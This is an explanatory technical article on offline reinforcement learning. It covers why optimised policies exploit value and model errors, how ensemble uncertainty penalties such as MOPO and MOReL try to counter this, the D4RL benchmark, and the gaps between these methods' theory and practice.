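# Ensemble uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning and their failures

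## Offline reinforcement learning and why an optimised policy seeks out errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In the usual, online form, the program repeatedly acts, records what happened and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset of past experience, with no further interaction with the environment. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. This suits fields such as driving and medicine, where trial and error can hurt people.

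Offline learning also creates a problem that online learning mostly avoids. Training searches for the policy with the highest estimated score, so it tends to favour actions whose value has been overestimated. An online program then tries those actions, gets poor rewards, and uses the new data to lower its estimates. An offline program collects no new data, so the overestimates remain.

One common defence since 2020 has been the uncertainty penalty. Researchers train an ensemble, a set of networks fitted to the same data for the same task, and lower the estimated score where the ensemble is uncertain, typically where its members disagree. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) and the concurrent method MOReL penalised uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) penalised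 disagreement about the value of actions with SAC-N, a method that sometimes needed hundreds of networks.

### States, actions and the Bellman update

Reinforcement learning is usually formalised as a Markov decision process. In a state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$, whose probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find a policy with a high expected return. In the offline setting, the agent has only a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The policy or mixture of policies that collected the dataset is called the behaviour policy.

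A toy example illustrates most of what follows. A cart has to travel along a track from point A, past point B, into a dock. It gets no reward between A and B. At B the controller chooses a speed. Going slow takes the cart into the dock for a reward of 1, while going fast tips it over for a reward of 0. Either choice ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going slow at B has a value of 1, and starting from A with a policy that goes slow at B has a value of 0.9. The driver who recorded the log was careful and never went fast at B.

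A critic, or Q-function, is a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In problems of any size it is a neural network. For each transition in the dataset, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the Bellman target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The target contains the critic's own estimate at the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Implementations usually compute this estimate from a slowly updated copy of the network, for stability. For the cart, the estimate at B settles at 1 from the recorded reward, and the estimate at A then settles at $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

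When there are only a few actions, the policy can simply take the one with the highest $Q$. Continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, cannot be enumerated, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. Training alternates between updating the critic towards its targets under the current actor and updating the actor by gradient ascent on the critic's value.

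### Out-of-distribution actions

The state, action, reward and next state in the target all come from the dataset, but the next action $a'$ comes from the current policy, which may choose actions that the behaviour policy never took. An action or state that the dataset covers thinly or not at all is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

Going fast at B is OOD. The neural network still outputs a value for it, but no training signal has corrected that value. Suppose it is 3. The actor switches to "fast", and the target at A becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, three times the correct value, even though the log recorded the move from A to B accurately. When the policy is run, the cart goes fast at B and tips over.

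Bootstrapping also amplifies the error in longer tasks. Suppose the track is a circuit, so that states recur, and at every step the policy finds an action that the critic overvalues by $\delta$. The estimates then settle at $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ above the true values, which is $9\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $99\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. If the critic instead always values the OOD action at 1.2 times the recorded one, each update with $\gamma = 0.9$ multiplies the value by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, and the estimates grow without limit. Researchers repeatedly saw this runaway overestimation in practice.

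In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the underlying mistake extrapolation error, in which an algorithm assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that the data does not contain. They demonstrated it with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one condition, they trained two DDPG agents side by side. One acted in the environment with a little exploration noise and stored every transition, while the other never acted and learned from the same growing store. Although the algorithm and data were identical, the agent that never acted did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable.

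Two further conditions rule out poor coverage and low-quality data as explanations. In the first, the offline agent learned from a million transitions collected by a deliberately noisy, exploratory agent. These should have covered plenty of actions, but the offline agent still performed well below the agent that had collected them. In the second, it learned from a million transitions collected by a trained expert. It soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, its values rose sharply, and it failed to learn. Expert data is good for imitation, but it is also narrow, which leaves more room for extrapolation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where existing algorithms scored below both an online learner and the behaviour policy.

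Missing data is the main cause but not the only one that Fujimoto and colleagues list. In a random environment, a finite dataset also gives a distorted sample of the next states. The training loss weights each state-action pair by how often the behaviour policy visited it, so pairs that are important for the new policy may get little weight. They also point out that the upward bias comes from the maximisation and is not built into extrapolation error. They therefore restricted the policy to actions that resemble those in the data. Such constraints work, but Yu and colleagues and An and colleagues both object that a policy tied to mediocre data tends to stay mediocre. An uncertainty penalty is attractive because it could in principle let the policy leave the data wherever the estimates remain trustworthy.

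### The same problem in a learned model

A second family of methods learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state (and usually the reward) from a state and an action. These methods can then train the policy on trajectories simulated with the model, called rollouts. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon.

This moves the error without removing it. A model fitted to the careful driver's log has seen only slow approaches to the dock, so it is likely to predict that a fast approach simply gets the cart there sooner. In the rollout, the cart docks and collects its reward. The Bellman target is now consistent with the imagined transition, but that transition is false. A policy that scores well in the learned model by steering towards situations where the model's errors raise its predicted return is said to engage in model exploitation.

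Most of the model-based methods in this line of work take their training loop from MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, designed for online learning. Earlier methods often ran the model from the start of the task, and small errors compounded over hundreds of steps. MBPO instead generates many short rollouts, each starting from a state in the real data and running the model for only $k$ steps under the current policy. It stores the simulated transitions and trains the actor and critic on them.

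The paper backs this with a lower bound on the true return $\eta[\pi]$ in terms of the return under branched rollouts. With its two policy-shift terms added together, the bound is

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(k\,\epsilon_{m'} + \frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the new policy. As rollouts get longer, the term in $\epsilon_\pi$ shrinks and the term in $\epsilon_{m'}$ grows, so a rollout length $k$ above zero is best if the model is accurate enough. But when Janner and colleagues assumed the worst case for how model error grows as the policy moves, the bound was tightest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model. They justified using the model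 by measuring this growth, which was slower than the worst case and slower still with more training data.

On Hopper, MBPO performed best when rollouts grew from 1 step to 15 during training, though a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but worse for training, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Direct tests for model exploitation found surprisingly little. Returns in the Hopper model tracked real returns closely, and across environments the model tended to underestimate returns. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, but MBPO collects fresh data with each new policy, which keeps $\epsilon_\pi$ small and corrects the model in the states the policy visits. In offline training, the policy keeps moving away from a fixed dataset, and as Yu and colleagues note, no further data will correct the model's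 errors outside it.

### The best of a hundred estimates

Selecting the action with the highest estimated value can cause overestimation by itself. Suppose a state has 100 available actions, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest one is expected to be too high by about 2.5.

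An and colleagues use an approximation for the smallest of $N$ normal draws, which by symmetry gives the largest as well:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\pi$ is, for once, the number 3.14. For $N = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$ the fraction is 0.994 and the result 2.51. With 10 actions the expected maximum is about 1.5 and with 1,000 about 3.2, so a wider search makes things worse, though slowly.

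The policy picks an action with an estimated value of 2.5 and gets 0. The Bellman target then passes the 2.5, discounted, to every state that leads to this one. In a real critic, neighbouring actions have similar errors, so there are fewer independent draws than actions. But an actor that follows the critic's gradient in a space of six or twenty-four dimensions is very good at finding actions with high estimates.

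### Errors that differ and errors that members share

Now replace the single critic with an ensemble and write member $i$'s estimate for action $a$ as

$$Q_i(a) = Q(a) + b(a) + e_i(a),$$

with $Q(a)$ the true value, $b(a)$ the error that all members have in common, and $e_i(a)$ the error peculiar to member $i$. Averaging helps a little before any penalty comes in. If there is no shared error, the mean of five members has an error of standard deviation 0.45 instead of 1, and the best of the hundred actions comes out at 1.1 instead of 2.5.

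A penalty replaces the mean by a lower confidence bound, the mean minus $\lambda$ times the spread across members. Suppose ten of the hundred actions are common in the data, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and the other ninety are absent from it, with errors of standard deviation 1. Without a penalty, the winner is nearly always an absent action, at about 2.5. Subtract three times the correct standard deviation from each estimate, and the best absent action lands on average near −0.5 and the best common one near −0.15. The policy now picks a common action in more than four draws out of five, and the value that enters the Bellman target is slightly too low. The individual errors are as large as they ever were; most of the big ones just no longer win. (Had the spread been equal for all hundred actions, the penalty would have lowered every score by the same amount and left the choice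 alone.)

The assumption that the standard deviation is correct can fail, because the spread across members depends only on $e_i$, not on the shared error $b$. Adding 3 to every member's estimate leaves their disagreement unchanged. If the members make the same errors on the ninety absent actions, the penalty is close to zero and the winner is back at 2.5. Raising $\lambda$ can make up for this only where $b$ and $e_i$ rise and fall together from action to action. Where the shared error is large and the disagreement small, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the scores of other actions first.

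Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they train on one dataset, with the same gaps, and usually have the same architecture and loss. Five models of the cart, all fitted to slow driving, may well all wrongly predict that a fast cart docks sooner. Critics often share a Bellman target too, so an error in the target affects all of them. How much of the error is shared in practice has to be measured, and much of the later argument about these penalties depends on the answer.

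Even a well-targeted penalty makes the policy avoid regions where the data is uninformative, including those where the true value is high. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this drawback in the general theory of pessimism.

### Training an ensemble, and two kinds of uncertainty

The usual recipe for an ensemble goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for its prediction, and training minimises

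$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A large predicted variance makes a miss cheaper but costs something through the logarithm, so the network does best by predicting the noise that is really there. One then trains $M$ such networks independently, with 5 as the recommended default. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different random order. That is all the diversity there is. The older technique of bagging, which gives each member its own resample of the data, made results worse in these experiments, plausibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. (MBPO resamples anyway.)

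Training makes the ensemble members' predictions similar on the data. Away from the data, their predictions differ because of their initial weights and the paths they took through training, and this disagreement is used as a proxy for uncertainty. However, it is not guaranteed to increase with the actual error.

Ignorance is one of two things that an uncertainty estimate can contain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, and more data does not remove it. An offline penalty should respond to the epistemic part, since that is where the estimates may be wrong. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, however, treat the ensemble as a mixture of distributions, and the variance of the mixture adds the two up:

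$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2}_{\text{spread of the means}},$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means.

Suppose five models predict where the cart will stop. On a wet stretch that the log covers thoroughly, all five predict a mean of 10 metres with a variance of 4, because carts slide by varying amounts there. On a stretch that the log never covers, they predict almost no noise, but their means are 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 metres. The total variance is about 4 in both cases, so a penalty on the total treats the two stretches alike, even though the models are right about the wet one. The variance of the means distinguishes them, since it is 0 on the wet stretch and 4 on the other, and many methods use it alone. In a small navigation example, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains five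 identical networks independently and uses the normalised variance of their predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

### The D4RL benchmark

Nearly all the evidence about these penalties comes from simulated tasks, and most of it comes from one suite, *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which provides datasets for offline training and simulators for testing the trained policies. Papers published in 2026 still report scores on it, including *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026).

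Scores are normalised:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

Scores are scaled so that an agent acting uniformly at random gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a return of −280.18 for the random agent and 12,135.0 for the expert. A return of 4,196.4 gives a score of $100 \times 4{,}476.6 / 12{,}415.2 = 36.1$. Scores can exceed 100 if an agent outperforms the expert. The expert differs between domains, so a 60 on one is hard to compare with a 60 on another.

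In the Gym locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d must run or hop forward. Each task has several datasets, which differ in the policy or policies that collected them. The table lists the HalfCheetah datasets with results for two of the baselines that Fu and colleagues ran: behaviour cloning, which just imitates the data, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, run offline without any safeguard. The size of the expert dataset is from *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

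| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions | Cloning | Offline SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | untrained policy | 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| medium | partly trained policy | 1,000,000 | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| medium-replay | everything seen while training up to medium | 101,000 | 38.4 | −2.4 |
| medium-expert | equal parts medium and expert | 2,000,000 | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| expert | fully trained policy | 998,999 | – | – |

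A score of 100 here is the performance of SAC trained online. When SAC is trained offline on medium data, it does worse than acting at random. Its best offline result comes from data collected by the random policy, the weakest of the behaviour policies, probably because random actions cover the action space most broadly. Both results fit well with extrapolation error.

Papers from 2021 to 2024 sometimes call the medium-replay datasets "mixed", as one table in the D4RL paper does, but the "mixed" dataset in D4RL's kitchen tasks is different. Fu and colleagues later released new Gym datasets, labelled v2, that fixed a problem with Hopper's performance, so scores on the old and new versions are not strictly comparable.

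The Adroit tasks use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. Each task has a "human" dataset of 25 demonstrations (about 5,000 transitions for the pen), a "cloned" dataset that is half demonstrations and half data from a policy trained to imitate them, and an "expert" dataset. High dimensions and little data make uncertainty hard to estimate. Data quality also varies widely. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports normalised scores of 70 to 90 for the human and cloned pen datasets and below 10 for their door and hammer counterparts.

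In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, which comes in three sizes (umaze, medium and large). The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and episodes last up to 700 or 1,000 steps, so the normalised score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. The recorded ant was usually heading somewhere else, so a policy has to combine parts of different trajectories, and its critic must propagate a single distant reward back through many bootstrapped targets. Offline SAC scored 0 on all six datasets.

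Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their D4RL suite does not explore randomness in the environment in any depth. A penalty that confuses aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty therefore does little harm on D4RL, but it might do much more in medicine or finance.

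## 2020: penalising uncertainty in a learned dynamics model

In 2020, two groups concurrently trained offline policies inside a learned dynamics model and penalised them for entering regions where the model was uncertain. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from every simulated reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) ends the simulated trajectory with a large negative reward when the models in an ensemble disagree too much.

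Each group proved a guarantee for its method that holds if the uncertainty estimate meets a certain condition, but ran its experiments with an estimate that nobody has shown to meet it. MOPO's short derivation makes the condition precise.

### How a wrong transition becomes a wrong return

Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned ones. A policy $\pi$ has the true return $\eta_M(\pi)$ and the return $\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$ in the model, and for now the reward function is known and the same in both. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return that $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ in the real environment. The effect of one wrong prediction is then

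$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

This is the difference in true value between the next state the model predicts and the state the policy would actually reach. A prediction error that doesn't change the value adds nothing to this difference.

The telescoping lemma adds these effects up. Imagine running the policy in the model for $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on, and call the expected return $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the true return and $W_\infty$ the return in the model. $W_{j+1}$ and $W_j$ differ in a single transition, which comes from the model in one case and from the environment in the other, so

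$$W_{j+1}-W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G^\pi(s_j,a_j)\big].$$

Summing over all $j$ cancels everything in between and leaves

$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)-\eta_M(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\big[G^\pi(s,a)\big], \qquad \bar{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[f] := \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the states $s_t$ come from rollouts in the model. (The weights in $\bar{\mathbb{E}}_\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, not to 1, which becomes important below.)

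We can check this with the cart. Suppose it collects its reward one step after docking, so that the dock has value 1 and a tipped cart has value 0. The policy goes fast at B, and the model predicts that the cart docks, but it actually tips. The return from A is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ in the model and 0 in reality, a difference of 0.81. The model is wrong only about the transition at B, where $G^\pi = 1$. The policy reaches B at step 1, so the right-hand side is also $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.81$.

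The states in this formula come from the model, so the algorithm can generate any number of them and apply a correction for model error directly to the simulated transitions. But $G^\pi$ contains the true value function, which is unknown.

### The penalised reward and its guarantee

Yu and colleagues replace $G^\pi$ with a worst case. Suppose that, for every policy, $V^\pi$ equals a constant $c$ times some function in a set $\mathcal F$. Then

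$$|G^\pi(s,a)| \le c\, d_{\mathcal F}\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big), \qquad d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|.$$

The distance $d_{\mathcal F}$ depends on what we assume about the value function. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, values never exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Then $\mathcal F$ can be the set of all functions between −1 and 1, with $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the total variation distance. If instead the value changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance between states, $c = L_v$ and $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance. For deterministic dynamics, this is the distance between the predicted and true next states. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because bounded rewards are a mild assumption, while the smoothness of the true value function is usually impossible to verify.

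Next comes the uncertainty estimate. An admissible error estimator is a function $u$ with

$$d_{\mathcal F}\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

MOPO sets $\lambda = \gamma c$ and trains the policy in the learned model with the penalised reward $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$. Write $\eta_{\tilde M}(\pi)$ for the return in this penalised model. The telescoping lemma and the two bounds give

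$$\eta_M(\pi) = \bar{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\big[r-\gamma G^\pi\big] \;\ge\; \bar{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\big[r-\lambda u\big] = \eta_{\tilde M}(\pi).$$

The penalised return is therefore a lower bound on the true return for every policy, so a policy cannot score higher in training than it will in use.

That alone would not make the policy any good, since a penalty of a million per step also yields a lower bound. The main theorem limits what the caution costs. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi) = \bar{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[u]$ be the total estimated error along the simulated trajectories of $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the penalised model. For any other policy $\pi$,

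$$\eta_M(\hat\pi) \ge \eta_{\tilde M}(\hat\pi) \ge \eta_{\tilde M}(\pi) = \eta_{\hat M}(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \ge \eta_M(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first inequality is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the penalised model. The last one is there because the model may also underestimate $\pi$, by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. Since $\pi$ was arbitrary,

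$$\eta_M(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\big[\eta_M(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\big].$$

Setting $\pi$ to the behaviour policy suggests that MOPO should do about as well as that policy, because the model ought to be accurate on the data that policy collected. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy, MOPO's shortfall depends on how accurate the model is along that policy's trajectories. Between these two cases, the maximum over $\pi$ balances the gain from leaving the data against the risk, and nobody has to choose the balance by hand.

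The guarantee requires an optimiser that finds the best policy in the penalised model and, most importantly, a $u$ that bounds the model's error everywhere. The bound must hold even where there is no data, because the optimiser can choose policies that go there, and a $u$ that is too small in one region can draw the policy into it. Yu and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies a valid $u$, and their proof does not show how to construct one.

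### What the theory would charge

Take $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Then $c=100$ and $\lambda=99$, so a total variation error of 1% costs 0.99 of reward. This wipes out nearly all of the best reward that a step can pay. (By the usual definition of total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, $d_{\mathcal F}$ is twice the distance, a factor that the paper's appendix drops. With rewards between 0 and 1 the factor cancels, because values then span a range of only 100. With rewards between −1 and 1 the cost doubles.)

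The guarantee is even looser. If $u = 0.01$ everywhere, then $\epsilon_u(\pi) = 0.01 \times 100 = 1$ for every policy, and the theorem guarantees a return within $2 \times 99 \times 1 = 198$ of the best. No return can exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous. To guarantee a return within 10 of the best, the error would have to stay below about 0.05% at every step.

Deterministic environments, such as the simulated robots of D4RL, cause a worse problem. The true next state is a single point, while the learned model outputs a Gaussian spread over a region. The total variation distance between them is therefore always 1, its maximum, however good the prediction. A penalty based on this distance would lower every reward by the same 99, whether the prediction was accurate or inaccurate. Only the Wasserstein version makes sense in these tasks, and it requires the smoothness constant that nobody can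 verify.

In their D4RL experiments, Yu and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 5. They searched mainly over 1 and 5, together with rollouts of 1 or 5 steps, and reported the best final performance for each dataset. These values can't be compared directly with 99, because the practical $u$ is not a total variation distance and has a different scale. But Yu and colleagues did not derive the size of the penalty from the theory. They leave the user to choose $\lambda$, larger if $u$ underestimates the true error and smaller if $u$ overestimates it.

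### What MOPO actually penalises

Each network in MOPO's ensemble outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu^i(s,a)$ and spread $\Sigma^i(s,a)$ for the next state and reward. The implemented reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_{i=1,\dots,N}\big\|\Sigma^i(s,a)\big\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. MOPO thus penalises the largest noise that any network predicts. At no point does the formula compare one network's mean with another's, so it does not measure ensemble disagreement. It would work with a single network.

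Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classify the penalty as "Max Aleatoric", which is what the formula computes. The 2020 paper describes it more broadly, with a heading for the practical algorithm that refers to "ensemble uncertainty" and a stated aim of capturing both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Lu, Ball and colleagues also describe a wider breakdown between theory and practice, because the theory requires a distance between the true and learned dynamics, while the algorithms use heuristics instead.

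For the five models that predict where the cart will stop, MOPO's penalty would be large on the wet stretch, where the models are right. It would be close to zero on the stretch that the log doesn't cover, where no data supports their predictions.

The penalty can still work because the D4RL simulators have almost no noise, so what a network learns to predict as noise on the training data is mostly the size of its own errors. If that prediction also rises away from the data, it can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. There is no guarantee that it rises, and Yu and colleagues say their estimator lacks theoretical backing.

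MOPO uses its ensemble to generate simulated transitions as well as to compute the penalty. Yu and colleagues train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. At each simulated step, the algorithm picks one of the five at random to produce the next state. A policy that relies on one network's mistake will therefore often get its next state from a different network. This makes the model harder to exploit even without the penalty, and the ablation suggests that this effect matters a good deal.

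### The ablation

Yu and colleagues compared several versions of the method on two D4RL datasets and on two tasks of their own that require the policy to behave differently from the data. In halfcheetah-jump, the data comes from training a HalfCheetah to run, and the new reward adds 15 times the height the robot gains. In ant-angle, the data comes from a four-legged robot that learned to run straight ahead, and the new reward is for running at a 30-degree angle. These tasks test the main claimed advantage of a penalty over a constraint, since a policy that stays close to the data keeps running as before.

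The table gives raw average returns with standard deviations across runs. The disagreement penalty is the largest distance between any network's mean prediction and the ensemble average. The true-error penalty is based on the actual distance between predicted and real next states, obtained from the simulator where possible.

| Version | halfcheetah-mixed | walker2d-mixed | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
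|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO (largest predicted noise) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| MOPO, disagreement penalty | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| MOPO, true-error penalty | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |
| MOPO, no penalty | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| MBPO | 5,598 ± 1,285 | 1,022 ± 586 | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 14 ± 66 |
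| MBPO, one network | 2,247 ± 581 | 500 ± 34 | −69 ± 1,936 | −720 ± 728 |

On halfcheetah-mixed, the penalty made almost no difference to the average return (6,406 with it and 6,409 without), but it made the returns vary less between runs. On walker2d-mixed, the penalised version scored about 500 higher, which is weak evidence given six runs and standard deviations of 611 and 359. The paper's statement that both penalties do significantly better than none therefore depends on the tasks that require generalisation. On ant-angle, the policies without a penalty made no progress, while the penalised ones reached 2,531. On halfcheetah-jump, the unpenalised version of MOPO had a standard deviation of 5,625, so at least some runs failed completely.

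The paper elsewhere describes MBPO as essentially MOPO without the penalty, yet the rows for MBPO and unpenalised MOPO differ by almost 4,000 on halfcheetah-jump. One row averages six runs and the other three, and the results vary widely, so the unpenalised average on that task is hardly stable. Even without the penalty, MBPO scored 2,971 there, well above the 1,809 of the best trajectory in the data. Much of the ability to generalise therefore came from the model, and the penalty made it reliable.

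Switching from predicted noise to disagreement changed nothing on the D4RL datasets and lowered returns by roughly a tenth on the other two tasks. Using the average predicted noise instead of the largest also had little effect on halfcheetah-jump (4,166 against 4,141, over three runs). Using an ensemble instead of one network made a much larger difference. Without a penalty, MBPO scored 5,598 on halfcheetah-mixed with an ensemble and 2,247 with one network. On these tasks, the ensemble was more useful for simulation than for estimating uncertainty.

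The true-error penalty was meant to show the best that the approach could achieve. It scored 578 more than MOPO on halfcheetah-mixed, about 4.7 points of normalised score, but slightly less than MOPO on halfcheetah-jump. Yu and colleagues conclude that their uncertainty estimate is good enough to leave only a small gap. But the true error is a distance between states, which only roughly approximates $G^\pi$, because $G^\pi$ depends on how much the error changes the value. Penalising the true error therefore need not work better than penalising an estimate of it, so these results are not quite an upper bound.

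In both tasks, MOPO's simulations used uniformly random actions instead of the policy's own because this worked better, perhaps by covering more unfamiliar states. The theory concerns the states that the policy visits in the model, so it does not cover this variant. On ant-angle, MOPO scored 2,531, a modest lead over the 2,333 of BRAC-v, the strongest model-free method, which penalises the value function where the policy departs from the behaviour policy.

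MOPO's performance fell as Yu and colleagues turned the ant's target direction further from the data. It averaged 2,571 at 45 degrees, below the best recorded trajectory's 3,169, then 841 ± 1,104 at 60 degrees and −503 at 90 degrees. A penalty can keep a policy from relying on bad predictions, but it does not make the predictions more accurate. On a simulator of HIV drug treatment, MOPO averaged 13,485 ± 3,901, compared with 11,709 for BEAR, a method that constrains the policy's actions. The best recorded trajectory scored 15,986, and an agent trained online scored about 25,700.

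### MOReL's hard stop

MOReL divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. A pair without this guarantee is unknown, even if the model is accurate there. A rollout follows the learned model from known pairs, but from an unknown pair it moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where the reward is $-\kappa$ at every step. Kidambi and colleagues call the result a pessimistic MDP.

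With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, being stuck in HALT is worth −100, the worst value any policy could have if rewards lie between −1 and 1. So entering an unknown region counts as the worst thing that could happen. For any policy, the theory then gives

$$\eta_M(\pi) \ge \eta_{\text{pess}}(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_0 - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\eta_{\text{pess}}$ is the return in the pessimistic MDP with $\kappa = R_{\max}$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size, and $D_0$ is the error in the estimated distribution of starting states. The lower bound is only approximate, unlike MOPO's, because errors inside the known region go unpenalised. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\alpha$ is 19,800, so these small errors must be very small indeed.

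How much the learned policy loses against the optimal one depends on the same errors and on one further term,

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,\tau}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the optimal policy first does something unknown. If it does so at step 100, this term is about 73, more than a third of the range between the worst and the best possible return. At step 500 it is 1.3. A rich dataset pushes that moment back.

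In practice, nobody can compute the total variation distance to the true dynamics, so MOReL uses disagreement. It trains four networks by the usual ensemble recipe and computes

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\big\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\big\|_2,$$

the largest distance between any two predictions of the next state. A pair is unknown if this exceeds a threshold, which the user has to tune. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this really is ensemble disagreement. On the stretch of track that the log never covers, the most distant predictions are 7 and 13 metres, so the discrepancy is 6. On the wet stretch it is 0. But if all four networks make the same mistake, the detector marks the pair as known, and the rollout carries on.

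Kidambi and colleagues also trained a policy without the detector, in the plain learned model, using the natural policy gradient, which improves the policy in small controlled steps. At first this policy did about as well as earlier model-free methods. After a few hundred steps, its performance often dropped sharply on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model. With the hard stop, the learning curves stayed stable and rose almost steadily. The return in the pessimistic MDP also followed the real return closely and never exceeded it by much, as the theory predicts.

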